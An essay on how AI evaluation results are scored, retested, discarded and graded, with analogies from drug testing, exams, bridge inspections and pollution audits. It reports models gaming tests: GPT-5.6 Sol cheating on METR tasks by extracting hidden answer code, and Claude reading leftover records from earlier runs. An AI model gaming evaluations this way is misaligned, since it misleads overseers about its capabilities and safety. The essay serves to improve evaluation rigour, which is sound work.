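The ranking depends on whether models are scored on completed tasks or partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 but had a slightly higher partial-credit score, because it got further on the tasks it failed to finish. Qwen-CUA-Max completed slightly more tasks than Opus 4.8 but had a lower partial-credit score. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer could still truthfully claim first place by choosing the measure that favors its model.

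A model's partial score is never lower than its completion rate, since a finished task earns full marks under both. Comparing one model's partial score with another's completion rate therefore makes the first model look better than it should. Readers could easily make this mistake with OpenAI's Astra announcement. The text reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but only a table further down identifies this as a partial score on the subset of tasks that work offline. Someone who compared it with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8 would conclude that Astra was three and a half times as good. On the measure OpenAI used, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

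Partial credit also gives the people who write the test more discretion, because they decide which steps get a checkpoint and how much each one is worth. *OSWorld 2.0* describes several checks on these choices, including having two people complete each task independently and review whether the weights are balanced. Some harms are hard to weigh. In one task, an agent published some code but leaked a secret key with it. A score that lets successes offset failures could treat the leak as a small deduction, so the benchmark uses separate safety reports to audit side effects like this.

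Publishing counts would help here too. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 20.6%, since 22 tasks make 20.4% and 23 make 21.3%. The figure could be 22 out of 107 or an average over several runs, but a reader can't tell which from the percentage.

### Retesting until something passes

Rerunning a failed test is reasonable if the first result was a mistake, but retesting until the product passes makes false passes much more likely. If an unsafe product has a chance q of passing any one test, its chance of passing at least one of k independent tests is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is the pass@k formula applied to the verdict. With q = 0.3, that chance is 66% for three tries and 97% for ten.

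The table shows how this affects both kinds of error, using the earlier 200-prompt test with its limit of "less than 5%". It compares a single test with two ways of using up to 600 prompts.

| Procedure | False pass, if the true rate is 6% | False fail, if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| One test of 200 prompts | 23% | 28% |
| Up to three tests, accepting any pass | 55% | 2% |
| One result from all 600 prompts together | 13% | 13% |

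Retesting a system until it passes nearly eliminates false fails, which explains its appeal to developers, but it more than doubles false passes. Pooling all the results reduces both errors, so the harm comes from discarding the failing results rather than from the extra testing.

Reporting the best of several settings has a similar effect. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are the highest the model reached at any effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. This favours the developer when the ability is desirable, but it is the cautious choice when the ability is dangerous, because an attacker would use the best setting.

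Drug manufacturers have argued about retests for decades. An article in BioPharm International, a trade magazine, describes "testing into compliance", in which a company tests a batch repeatedly until one sample is within the accepted range, then releases the batch based on that result. The leading case is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, which the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in 1993. The US government had sued Barr, a generic drug maker, over its manufacturing and testing, and accused it of, among other things, discarding failing results whenever a retest passed.

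The government argued that a single result outside the specification fails the whole batch unless the company can invalidate that result. Barr argued that a batch fails only when further tests confirm the result. Judge Alfred Wolin rejected the government's position as extreme, since under it one bad tablet in a million would fail a batch. But he also found that Barr's past investigations of failing results fell far short of what the regulations required.

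His solution was to make retesting depend on the cause of the failure. After a failing result, the analyst and a supervisor must first review the calculations, procedure and instrument, and record their findings. If the laboratory made a mistake, a limited retest can replace the original result. If the review is inconclusive, the company must do more extensive retesting. If the fault was in the manufacturing, the original result is genuine and the batch fails regardless of further testing.

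The court left it to scientific judgment how many passing retests are enough to overcome an unexplained failure, but noted an FDA inspector's testimony that three passes out of four tests, or five out of six, would not be enough, while seven out of eight possibly would. Suppose a bad batch has a 30% chance of passing each test. After an initial failure, it has a 30% chance of passing one retest but only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of passing seven in a row. But a good batch with a 90% chance of passing each test would also fail to pass seven in a row about half the time.

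That calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but retests may not be. The District Court defined a retest as another test on the same sample. If the original sample came from an unusually good part of the batch, all seven retests would share the error. Taking a new sample avoids this, but it also gives a company another way to replace an unwelcome result. The court therefore allowed it only where the official drug standards provide for it or evidence shows that the first sample was unrepresentative.

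The court also required companies to decide in advance when retesting will stop, and warned against averages that hide failures. If a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of its labelled strength and three tests give 89%, 89% and 92%, the average of 90% passes even though two of the three results fail. The court said such results call for more testing.

Wolin ordered Barr to recall batches of seven medicines and to stop distributing others until it completed studies of its manufacturing process, but refused to shut the company down (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Orders Drug Recall at Barr Laboratories*, 1993). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then took 13 years to issue final guidance on the subject (Burgess, *Calculating the Reportable Result from Retest Data*, 2013). Some companies feared that an early draft of the guidance would restrict retests and averaging too tightly (Pink Sheet,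 *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS*).

FDA issued the final guidance in 2006. Its central requirement, as summarised in Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006), is that a company must investigate a failing result and find a valid reason before invalidating it. The current version, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), clarified how companies should handle outliers and averages, two of the issues in the Barr case.

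### Discarding runs

AI testers face a version of the same problem when a model cheats. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

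METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the promise would not have applied to Sol under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, but would have applied under either alternative.

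The order of the three estimates follows from how each one treats cheating. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding always gives a result between the other two or equal to one of them. The differences were much larger for Sol because discarding left METR with no data on several of the long tasks most informative about a high time horizon.

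Discarding runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, discarding removes runs that would have been failures and overstates its capability. Counting cheating as failure can understate capability, because a model that found a shortcut might have managed the task without one. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate and therefore the most lenient verdict on whether a model exceeds a safety limit.

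METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The calculation also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any run in which it missed the cheating would have counted as a success.

Calculating a time horizon requires every run to be graded as a success or a failure, so testers have to set a pass threshold for tasks with a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs. Anthropic reports that METR found several tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score, while the grading required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instructions exactly failed, and models that ignored the stated goal got better results.

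Evaluators must also decide how to score a broken test. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by exploring new environments, used the 82 offline tasks in OSWorld 2.0. One task had no valid score after a setup failure. The paper counts it as zero and uses the same denominator for every agent it compares. Dropping the task would have raised an average of 50% to only 50.6%. With ten runs instead of 82 tasks, dropping one would have raised a score of 50% to 56%.

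Excluding a few samples can change the outcome even in a larger sample if the overall result is near the limit. In the first half of 2015, Flint, Michigan, tested 71 samples of tap water for lead. US rules compare the 90th percentile with a limit of 15 parts per billion (ppb), above which the water supplier must take action. With all 71 samples, the 90th percentile was 18 ppb. State officials had the city drop two samples, which contained 104 and 20 ppb, and the 90th percentile of the remaining 69 was 11 ppb, which met the limit.

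With 71 samples, the 90th percentile is the eighth-highest reading. Removing two of the seven higher readings moved the 90th percentile to what had been the tenth-highest reading. One of the dropped samples contained five times as much lead as the other, but this made no difference because a percentile depends on how many readings are above it, not on how high they are.

Officials said they excluded the 104 ppb sample because it came from a home with a water filter, and the other because it did not come from a private home. The filter was a poor reason, since filters normally remove lead and could not explain a high reading. A rule about eligible buildings can justify dropping a sample, but only if someone also checks whether the buildings with low readings were eligible.

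The main condition for legitimately excluding a run is that the reason must apply regardless of the result. If a model succeeds in half of its runs, and the tester inspects only the failures and finds reasons to drop a fifth of them, the success rate rises from 50% to 56%, even if every reason is plausible. Faults in the test can also produce successes. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records left over from earlier runs. A tester who removes failures caused by the software should also remove successes like these.

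Discarding a result also requires evidence of the fault. In studies that use past batches to show that a manufacturing process works, the District Court allowed companies to exclude a result only if an investigation had traced it to an analyst's or operator's error. Companies had to keep results that a successful retest had only called into question, and document the reason for any batch they left out. Writing the rules for exclusion before the test makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards.

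In the network test, the tester could discard the run with no completed steps if the logs showed that the target server never started and the tester checked the other nine runs for the same fault. A replacement run would keep the total at ten. If the logs showed that the server was working, the tester would have to keep the score of zero.

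## Human inspectors and markers near the pass line

Two graders can score the same run differently, even when the tester keeps every run and fixes every rule in advance. The difference can be scatter, where some graders are a little harsh and others a little generous with no overall tendency, or leniency, a drift towards passing results close to the limit. Either can turn a fail into a pass, but averaging several graders' scores reduces scatter and not the leniency they share.

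Most of the good evidence comes from inspections and exams outside AI, where researchers had many comparable results and some way to check them.

### Scatter among bridge inspectors

State inspectors in the United States examine highway bridges mostly by eye. They rate the main parts of each bridge, such as the deck and the beams that carry it, on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The Federal Highway Administration uses these ratings to distribute money among the states and to decide whether a repair project qualifies for federal help.

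The national bridge inspection standards date from 1971, but FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) describes the first comprehensive study of how reliable the inspections are. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies completed ten inspection tasks on seven test bridges, all with the same information, instructions and tools. According to UTRC, a university research centre for transport, each part of a bridge received four or five different ratings. FHWA predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two, as in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point.

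Scatter of this size produces many false passes even when inspectors are not lenient. Suppose a bridge needs a rating of at least 5 to stay open to heavy lorries. Each inspector forms an impression that varies around the deserved rating with a standard deviation of one point, then rounds it to a whole number. The table shows how often a bridge would pass with scatter alone, and then if inspectors also raised half of their 4s to 5.

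| Deserved rating | Passes with scatter alone | Passes with scatter and leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 7% | 19% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 81% |
| 6 | 93% | 96% |

With scatter alone, a bridge that deserves a 4 passes 31% of the time, and one that deserves a 5 fails equally often. If inspectors are also lenient, the bridge that deserves a 4 passes 50% of the time, and the one that deserves a 5 fails only 19% of the time.

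Some of the scatter seemed to come from the inspectors and their working conditions. The ratings appeared to correlate with the light, the inspectors' eyesight, their fear of traffic and how rushed they were. Only a few teams checked the deck for delamination (layers of concrete coming apart) during routine inspections, so the others had less to base their ratings on.

FHWA also studied in-depth inspections, which are meant to find particular defects such as cracks in welds, and concluded that inspectors were unlikely to find them by eye alone. Unlike scatter, missed defects nearly always push the verdict towards a pass.

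### Wrong verdicts in the MOT test

Garages carry out the MOT test, an annual roadworthiness check for British cars more than three years old. Each year, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency sends expert examiners to retest a random sample of vehicles. In the 2023–24 survey, they retested 1,487 vehicles and found that 10.7% of the cars that had passed should have failed, according to What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars*. The magazine obtained the results through a freedom of information request.

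With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is hardly different from the 10.1% in the 2021–22 survey. It is probably a real improvement, though, on the 13.58% that What Car? reported for 2019–20.

The 2021–22 survey, which covered 1,732 cars according to DJS Research's *One in 10 cars that pass MOT should have failed, finds survey* (2023), found errors in both directions. RAC, a British motoring organisation, reported that 12.2% of verdicts were wrong, that 10.1% of the cars that passed should have failed, and that 2.1% of the cars that failed should have passed. These figures can't all be right as worded, because the overall error rate would have to be between the rates for passes and fails. Since 10.1 and 2.1 add up to exactly 12.2, both are probably shares of all the cars tested. In that case, more than 10.1% of passes were wrong, and the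 2023–24 figure may have the same problem.

If garages failed 30% of the cars in the sample, the experts would have failed 38%. In that case, the garages passed about 27% of the cars that the experts would have failed, but failed only about 3% of those that the experts would have passed.

Such lopsided errors may come from honest oversight rather than leniency. Testers sometimes overlook a corroded brake pipe but seldom see corrosion that isn't there, so their mistakes tend to be false passes. The experts can make mistakes too. Comparing verdicts shows how often the experts and the garage disagree, but not whether the garage missed a defect or excused it. Where a test produces a score, the pattern of scores near the limit gives better evidence of leniency.

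### How researchers measure bunching

Bunching is an excess of results just on the passing side of a limit, with too few just beyond it. If graders ignore the limit and nobody else aims for it, the number of results should change smoothly from one score to the next. To measure bunching, a researcher has to estimate how many results each score would have had in that case.

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 65. A researcher counts the papers at each score and chooses a window where markers might have changed the result, here 60 to 65. She fits a smooth curve to the counts outside the window, then extends it across the window to get the expected counts. In this example, the curve predicts 1,000 papers at each score from 60 to 65, but the actual counts are 560 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,200 at 65.

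missing below the pass mark = 5 × (1,000 − 560) = 2,200

excess at the pass mark = 3,200 − 1,000 = 2,200

The two numbers match, as they should if markers moved papers from one side to the other. The markers raised 2,200 of the 5,000 papers that belonged just below the pass mark, or 44%. In real data the two numbers differ a little, so the researcher can average them:

papers moved = ½ × [sum of (expected − observed) below the limit + sum of (observed − expected) at or above it]

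The weak point is the curve, which misses the real shape of the distribution if it is too stiff. If the window is too narrow, some altered scores remain in the data used to fit the curve.

The scoring system can also create spikes. New York State uses charts to convert raw points into final scores. On a biology exam in June 2004, two raw scores converted to 77, so 1,820 students got 77, about twice as many as got 76 or 78. A spike like that at the pass mark would look like leniency. Researchers can remove it by dividing the number of students at each final score by the number of raw scores that convert to that score.

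The McCrary density test, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008, asks only whether the distribution jumps at the limit. The researcher sorts the results into narrow bins, none of which straddles the limit. She then smooths the counts separately on each side, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the limit. This produces two estimates of the density at the limit, f₁ from the passing side and f₂ from the failing side. The test statistic is the difference between their logarithms, divided by its standard error:

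z = (ln f₁ − ln f₂) / standard error

If the density is 1.5 times as high on the passing side and the standard error is 0.1, z is about 4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

The McCrary test can be run without assuming how far graders would change a score, but it doesn't estimate how many results they changed. It can miss manipulation if some graders raise results while others lower them. It also assumes a continuous measurement, so it can give misleading results when scores are whole numbers, as exam marks usually are.

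### The Regents exams in New York

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, used the curve-fitting method on New York State's Regents exams. Students had to pass these exams in five core subjects to graduate from high school. The two important pass marks were 55 for the most basic diploma and 65 for the standard one. Teachers at each student's own school marked the exams.

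The data covered 1.6 million exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between the school years 2003–04 and 2009–10. Dee and colleagues could choose the window of scores from the marking rules. The state required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored 60 to 64, and head teachers could order the same for papers that scored 50 to 54. In English, one extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, so a marker who wanted to pass a student with a 63 had to raise the score to 67. The window for English therefore extended a few points above the pass mark.

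Teachers had raised an estimated 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all the exams. The number of scores missing below the pass marks was close to the number of extra scores above them. Tests for younger students in New York City also had important pass marks, but the state marked them centrally, and the scores showed no bunching.

Pressure on schools doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Teachers raised 60% of near-limit scores before the federal government and the city began to judge schools by their results, and 42% afterwards. In a randomized trial of bonuses for better results, teachers raised 41% of these scores in schools offered the bonuses and 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

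The habit seems to have depended on which group of teachers was marking. Teachers raised 24% of near-limit scores at the school with the tenth-percentile rate, compared with 56% at the ninetieth percentile. A school's earlier rate strongly predicted its later one in subjects where the same teachers stayed, but barely predicted it where they had all left.

A chemistry exam in June 2001 was entirely multiple choice, so markers had nothing to interpret. The scores still bunched at the pass marks, although less than in comparable exams with written answers. Someone had presumably altered answers or marks, which is closer to fraud than to discretion.

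In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published analyses of the suspicious scores. That May, the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that had narrowly failed. New York City then moved marking to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked the exams. Some schools joined a pilot in 2012, and the rest followed by 2013. The table gives the estimated share of scores near the 65-point cutoff that teachers raised.

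| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: local marking, with second marking of near-fails | 73% | 62% |
| 2011: local marking, no second marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012: central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013: central marking everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The 2010 figures are higher than the 44% average partly because the lower pass mark no longer mattered for most students, which made the 65 mark more important.

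The 2012 results are the most informative because both groups of schools were under the same ban on second marking, but bunching disappeared only where outsiders marked the papers. The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, although Dee and colleagues found no sign of systematic selection. They also could not tell whether central marking alone would have been enough, because the ban came first.

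### Mercy as a correction of the test

The teachers' defence is that an exam is an imperfect measure. A student may have had a bad day, or a marker may have been too harsh, and a teacher who knows the student may recognise that a 64 is too low. A student who is wrongly failed can lose a diploma, so it seems reasonable to review the near-fails.

Re-marking only the near-fails produces more false passes and fewer false fails, even if every marker is honest. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and marking errors have a standard deviation of two points. A student who deserves 63 then has a 16% chance of passing. If every paper that scores between 60 and 64 gets a second, independent marking that replaces the first, that chance rises to 28%. For a student who deserves 66, the chance of failing drops from 31% to 10%. A school may prefer this balance, but it has in effect lowered the pass mark. Re-marking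 the near-passes as well would remove the bias.

Honest second marking also can't explain the New York results. It would have moved papers to a range of scores on both sides of the pass mark, whereas almost all the excess in maths and science was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, a fair marker who added an essay point to a paper with 60 would have moved it to 64, partly refilling the gap there, but 64 was if anything rarer than the scores below it. Dee and colleagues point out that correcting only the errors that hurt the student, and stopping as soon as the student passes, is still manipulation.

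Teachers' choice of students also counts against the defence that they were using their knowledge to correct unrepresentative scores. Among students near the pass marks, those with higher earlier test scores were slightly less likely to have their scores raised, though on this defence they should have benefited most. Earlier scores are only a rough guide to what a teacher knows about a student, but teachers were also less likely to help students with records of absence or misbehaviour, which a maths exam does not measure. Black and Hispanic students were also less likely to get help.

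Raising a score helped some students and hurt others. To estimate the effects, Dee and colleagues compared students who scored near the 65 mark with those who scored higher, and looked at how each group's outcomes changed after the reforms. Out of every 100 students who failed because teachers had stopped raising scores, about 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with a normal diploma. Another 23 would not have graduated even with a raised score. About 17 did not graduate but would have with a raised score. The remaining ten benefited from failing, because they studied the material again, passed, and went on to courses for an advanced diploma that they would otherwise have skipped.

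The estimate of ten has a standard error of about five, so the true number could be close to zero. The effect on graduation is much more certain. Raised scores allowed about 1,000 more students across the city to graduate each year.

On these estimates, leniency helped more students than it hurt. This argument for leniency applies poorly to safety tests, though. A student who passes undeservedly bears much of the harm, such as being unprepared for the next course, but when an inspector leniently passes a weak bridge, the people who drive over it bear the risk.

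### When the tested party aims at the limit

Manufacturers, as well as graders, can cause bunching. A manufacturer that knows the limit may improve its product just enough to pass, because further improvement costs money. In *Car Notches* (2012), the economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod described this behaviour among carmakers in the United States. The government rounds fuel-economy figures for the labels on new cars and taxes inefficient cars in steps, so a tiny improvement can earn a better label or a lower tax. Sallee and Slemrod found more cars than expected just on the favourable side of these cutoffs and fewer just on the other side. They concluded that carmakers were fine-tuning their cars to reach the favourable side. If so, even an honest laboratory would report bunched results.

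Scores can also bunch above the pass mark, even with perfect marking, if students retake an exam until they pass. Dee and colleagues avoided this by counting only each student's first attempt. Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65 either, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into final scores.

When the tested party can aim for a result just inside the limit, the best evidence of whether the grader invented the result is a second measurement by someone with no stake in the verdict. If a factory really operates just inside a pollution limit, the second reading will be close to the first, but it will usually differ if the grader made the first one up.

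Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

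The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. These repeat readings are called back-checks.
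- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the plants' auditors. The limit for suspended particulate matter (fine dust and soot) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings that fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

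| Plants | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but 59% did in the back-checks. The back-check readings did not bunch at the limit as the auditors' readings did, which they would have if plants had been aiming for the limit or the government had set it where most plants already operated. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up results that narrowly complied. Some plants with very low emissions also got readings just inside the limit, perhaps because inventing a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

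Auditors reported far more violations under the new system, and plants cleaning up for the visit can't explain that difference. Plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers would, so either group could have run its filters on the day of the audit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in 29% of readings. The new system reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

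About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. Many of these plants still remained over the limit, so a pass rate alone would have missed most of the benefit. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance.

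Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But the trial didn't randomize when the bonus began, so something else could have caused the jump.

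### Why a handful of results is not enough

The New York study could detect bunching because it had so many exams. With only a few results, chance easily produces the same pattern.

Suppose a researcher looks only at results so close to a limit that, if nobody interferes, each is equally likely to fall on either side. Four results out of four would fall on the passing side by chance one time in 16. If graders raised 44% of the near-fails, as in New York, 72% of these results would end up on the passing side. The researcher would need about 30 near-limit results to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If graders raised only 10% of the near-fails, she would need about 600. If one result in ten falls that close to the limit, she would need about 300 results in total in the first case and 6,000 in the second.

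When Dee and colleagues compared schools, they left out any exam sitting in which fewer than ten of a school's students scored in the window. They also warned that random error could exaggerate the differences between schools, although the schools near the tenth and ninetieth percentiles each had around 1,000 exams in the window.

An AI developer may publish only a few results a year that bear on its own limits. A single narrow pass, such as Grok 4.1's on the dishonesty test, is no evidence of bunching. A developer could get the same result with fair grading if it trained its model until it just met the limit. To distinguish this from lenient grading, someone would have to score the model's replies again, preferably without knowing the first scores.

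Even clear bunching doesn't show which results a grader changed. In the invented exam, 3,200 students scored exactly 65. Markers had raised 2,200 of them to that score and the other 1,000 had earned it, but no one could tell from the scores alone which students were in which group.

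## Automated graders of AI systems and how they differ from people

The New York teachers probably raised scores out of sympathy, which software doesn't have. Researchers who test AI models leave much of the grading to programs and other AI models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested language models for harmful replies. Only 13 used human graders, while 39 used classifiers (models trained to label text, for example as safe or unsafe) and 35 used LLM judges (general language models given grading instructions in a prompt).

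Automated graders make mistakes too. A single grader usually scores the whole test, so its mistakes don't average out as differences among several human graders would.

### Programs, judges and experts

A code-based grader is a program that checks a fixed condition. It may compare an answer with a stored one (exact match) or run code that a model wrote and check the results (unit tests). It is fast and cheap to run, and it normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Its typical error is to reject a correct answer written in a form its author didn't expect, such as "0.05" where the answer key has "5%".

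An LLM judge can handle free text and unexpected answers, but it may interpret the grading rule differently than a person would, or inconsistently between runs. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate judges against human experts and to let a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Human experts are the usual standard for checking automated graders, but they are slow and expensive and disagree with each other.

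Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In a test for a dangerous ability, a broken task makes the model look safe.

### How judge errors change a failure rate

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 replies, of which 40 are truly harmful. Its detection rate, the share of harmful replies it flags, is 0.90, so it catches 36. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, is 0.02, so it also flags about 19 of the other 960. It reports 55 harmful replies, or 5.5%. In general:

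observed = true × detection rate + (1 − true) × false-alarm rate

The table applies the formula to two models under a limit of "less than 5%".

| True rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Observed rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 5.5% | Fail |
| 6% | 0.70 | 0.005 | 4.7% | Pass |

The safer model fails and the more dangerous one passes because different judges scored them. In the 200-prompt test, where chance also affects the result, the model with a true rate of 4% fails about 67% of the time, up from 28% with perfect grading. The model with a true rate of 6% passes 54% of the time, up from 23%.

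When the limit is low, false alarms matter much more than missed detections. At a true rate of 5%, there are 19 harmless replies for every harmful one. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point therefore adds 0.95 points to the observed rate, while lowering the detection rate by one point removes only 0.05.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio input, compares an LLM judge with human annotators on 500 replies. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 replies that the annotators labelled unsafe, but also 43 of the 314 they considered safe. Judge and annotators agreed on 90.8% of the replies, and the false-alarm rate was 13.7%. If that rate held for other models, a model that never gave a harmful reply would have an observed rate of 13.7% and fail a 5% limit. The real figure could be lower, because plain refusals may be easier to judge than the harmless replies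 in this sample. *SARSteer* treats the judge's rates as upper bounds on the true ones, which makes a pass under this judge credible, though few models would pass.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true = (observed − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it for disease screening in 1978. For the first model in the table, it gives (5.52 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 4%, which is the true rate.

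The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flags two of 100 harmless replies. The estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 7%. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, an observed rate of 5.5% becomes 5.6% after correction, and the model fails. If it is 7%, the corrected rate is about −2%, which is impossible. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship in a hypothesis test that allows for this uncertainty.

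### CORE-Bench: 17 points from regrading

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In the hardest version, the agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Princeton leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists two scores for the same run of Claude Opus 4.5, 77.78% from the automated grader and 95.5% after people checked the answers.

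*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note by the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with the Princeton team's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran it with his company's scaffold, Claude Code. Carlini also told the team about errors in the grading, which the team then checked.

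Some of the errors involved decimal places. The team had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new run should fall 95% of the time. This worked when the three results varied a little, but when they were identical, the interval shrank to a single value and the grader rejected answers that differed from it only by a tiny numerical error. In Anthropic's example, the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". Under ASTM's rounding method, "96.12" would have passed if the task had asked for two decimal places.

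Other tasks were vague, and the grader rejected valid interpretations of them. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct technique that the team hadn't anticipated. The team checked the model's answers on eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. The team removed a ninth task because the data needed for it was no longer online.

These counts are slightly inconsistent. The leaderboard's percentages fit a benchmark of 45 tasks, so the automated grader had passed 35. Accepting eight more and dropping one task should give 43 of 44, or 97.7%. But Kapoor reports two remaining failures, which makes 42 of 44, or 95.5%. Perhaps the grader had already passed one of the eight in this run.

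Anthropic's article describes a score rising from 42% to 95% after "fixing bugs and using a less constrained scaffold". The change of scaffold added 36 points, and the regrading added about 17 or 18, roughly a third of the rise. Changing the scaffold doesn't always raise the score. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the Princeton scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

The regrading also changed the team's decision about whether to open a second, private set of papers for testing, which they had planned to do once an agent scored above 80%. The automated score was just below that, and the corrected score was well above it. If CORE-Bench had measured a dangerous ability with a limit of 80%, the automated grader would have placed a model that could do nearly every task under the limit.

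The errors had attracted little attention because the best agents scored only around 20% when the team built the benchmark. A grader that rejects 18% of correct answers lowers the score of an agent that solves 20% of the tasks by less than 4 percentage points, but it lowers the score of one that solves 95% by 17 points. Grading that was good enough for weak models can therefore become misleading as models improve.

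This is the only run on the leaderboard with a manually checked score, so its 95.5% and the 62.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from different grading methods as well as different models. Checking mainly the answers the grader rejected also favours the model, just as re-marking only the near-fails favours students.

### Unit tests that err in both directions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, a change to the code that should fix it. The grader then runs unit tests that come from the original project and are hidden from the agent.

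OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. Of these, 49 had tests that required particular implementation details. In one case, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. For one problem, the tests covered three bugs although the description covered only one.

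OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems are sound, 16% of the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no honest solution could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

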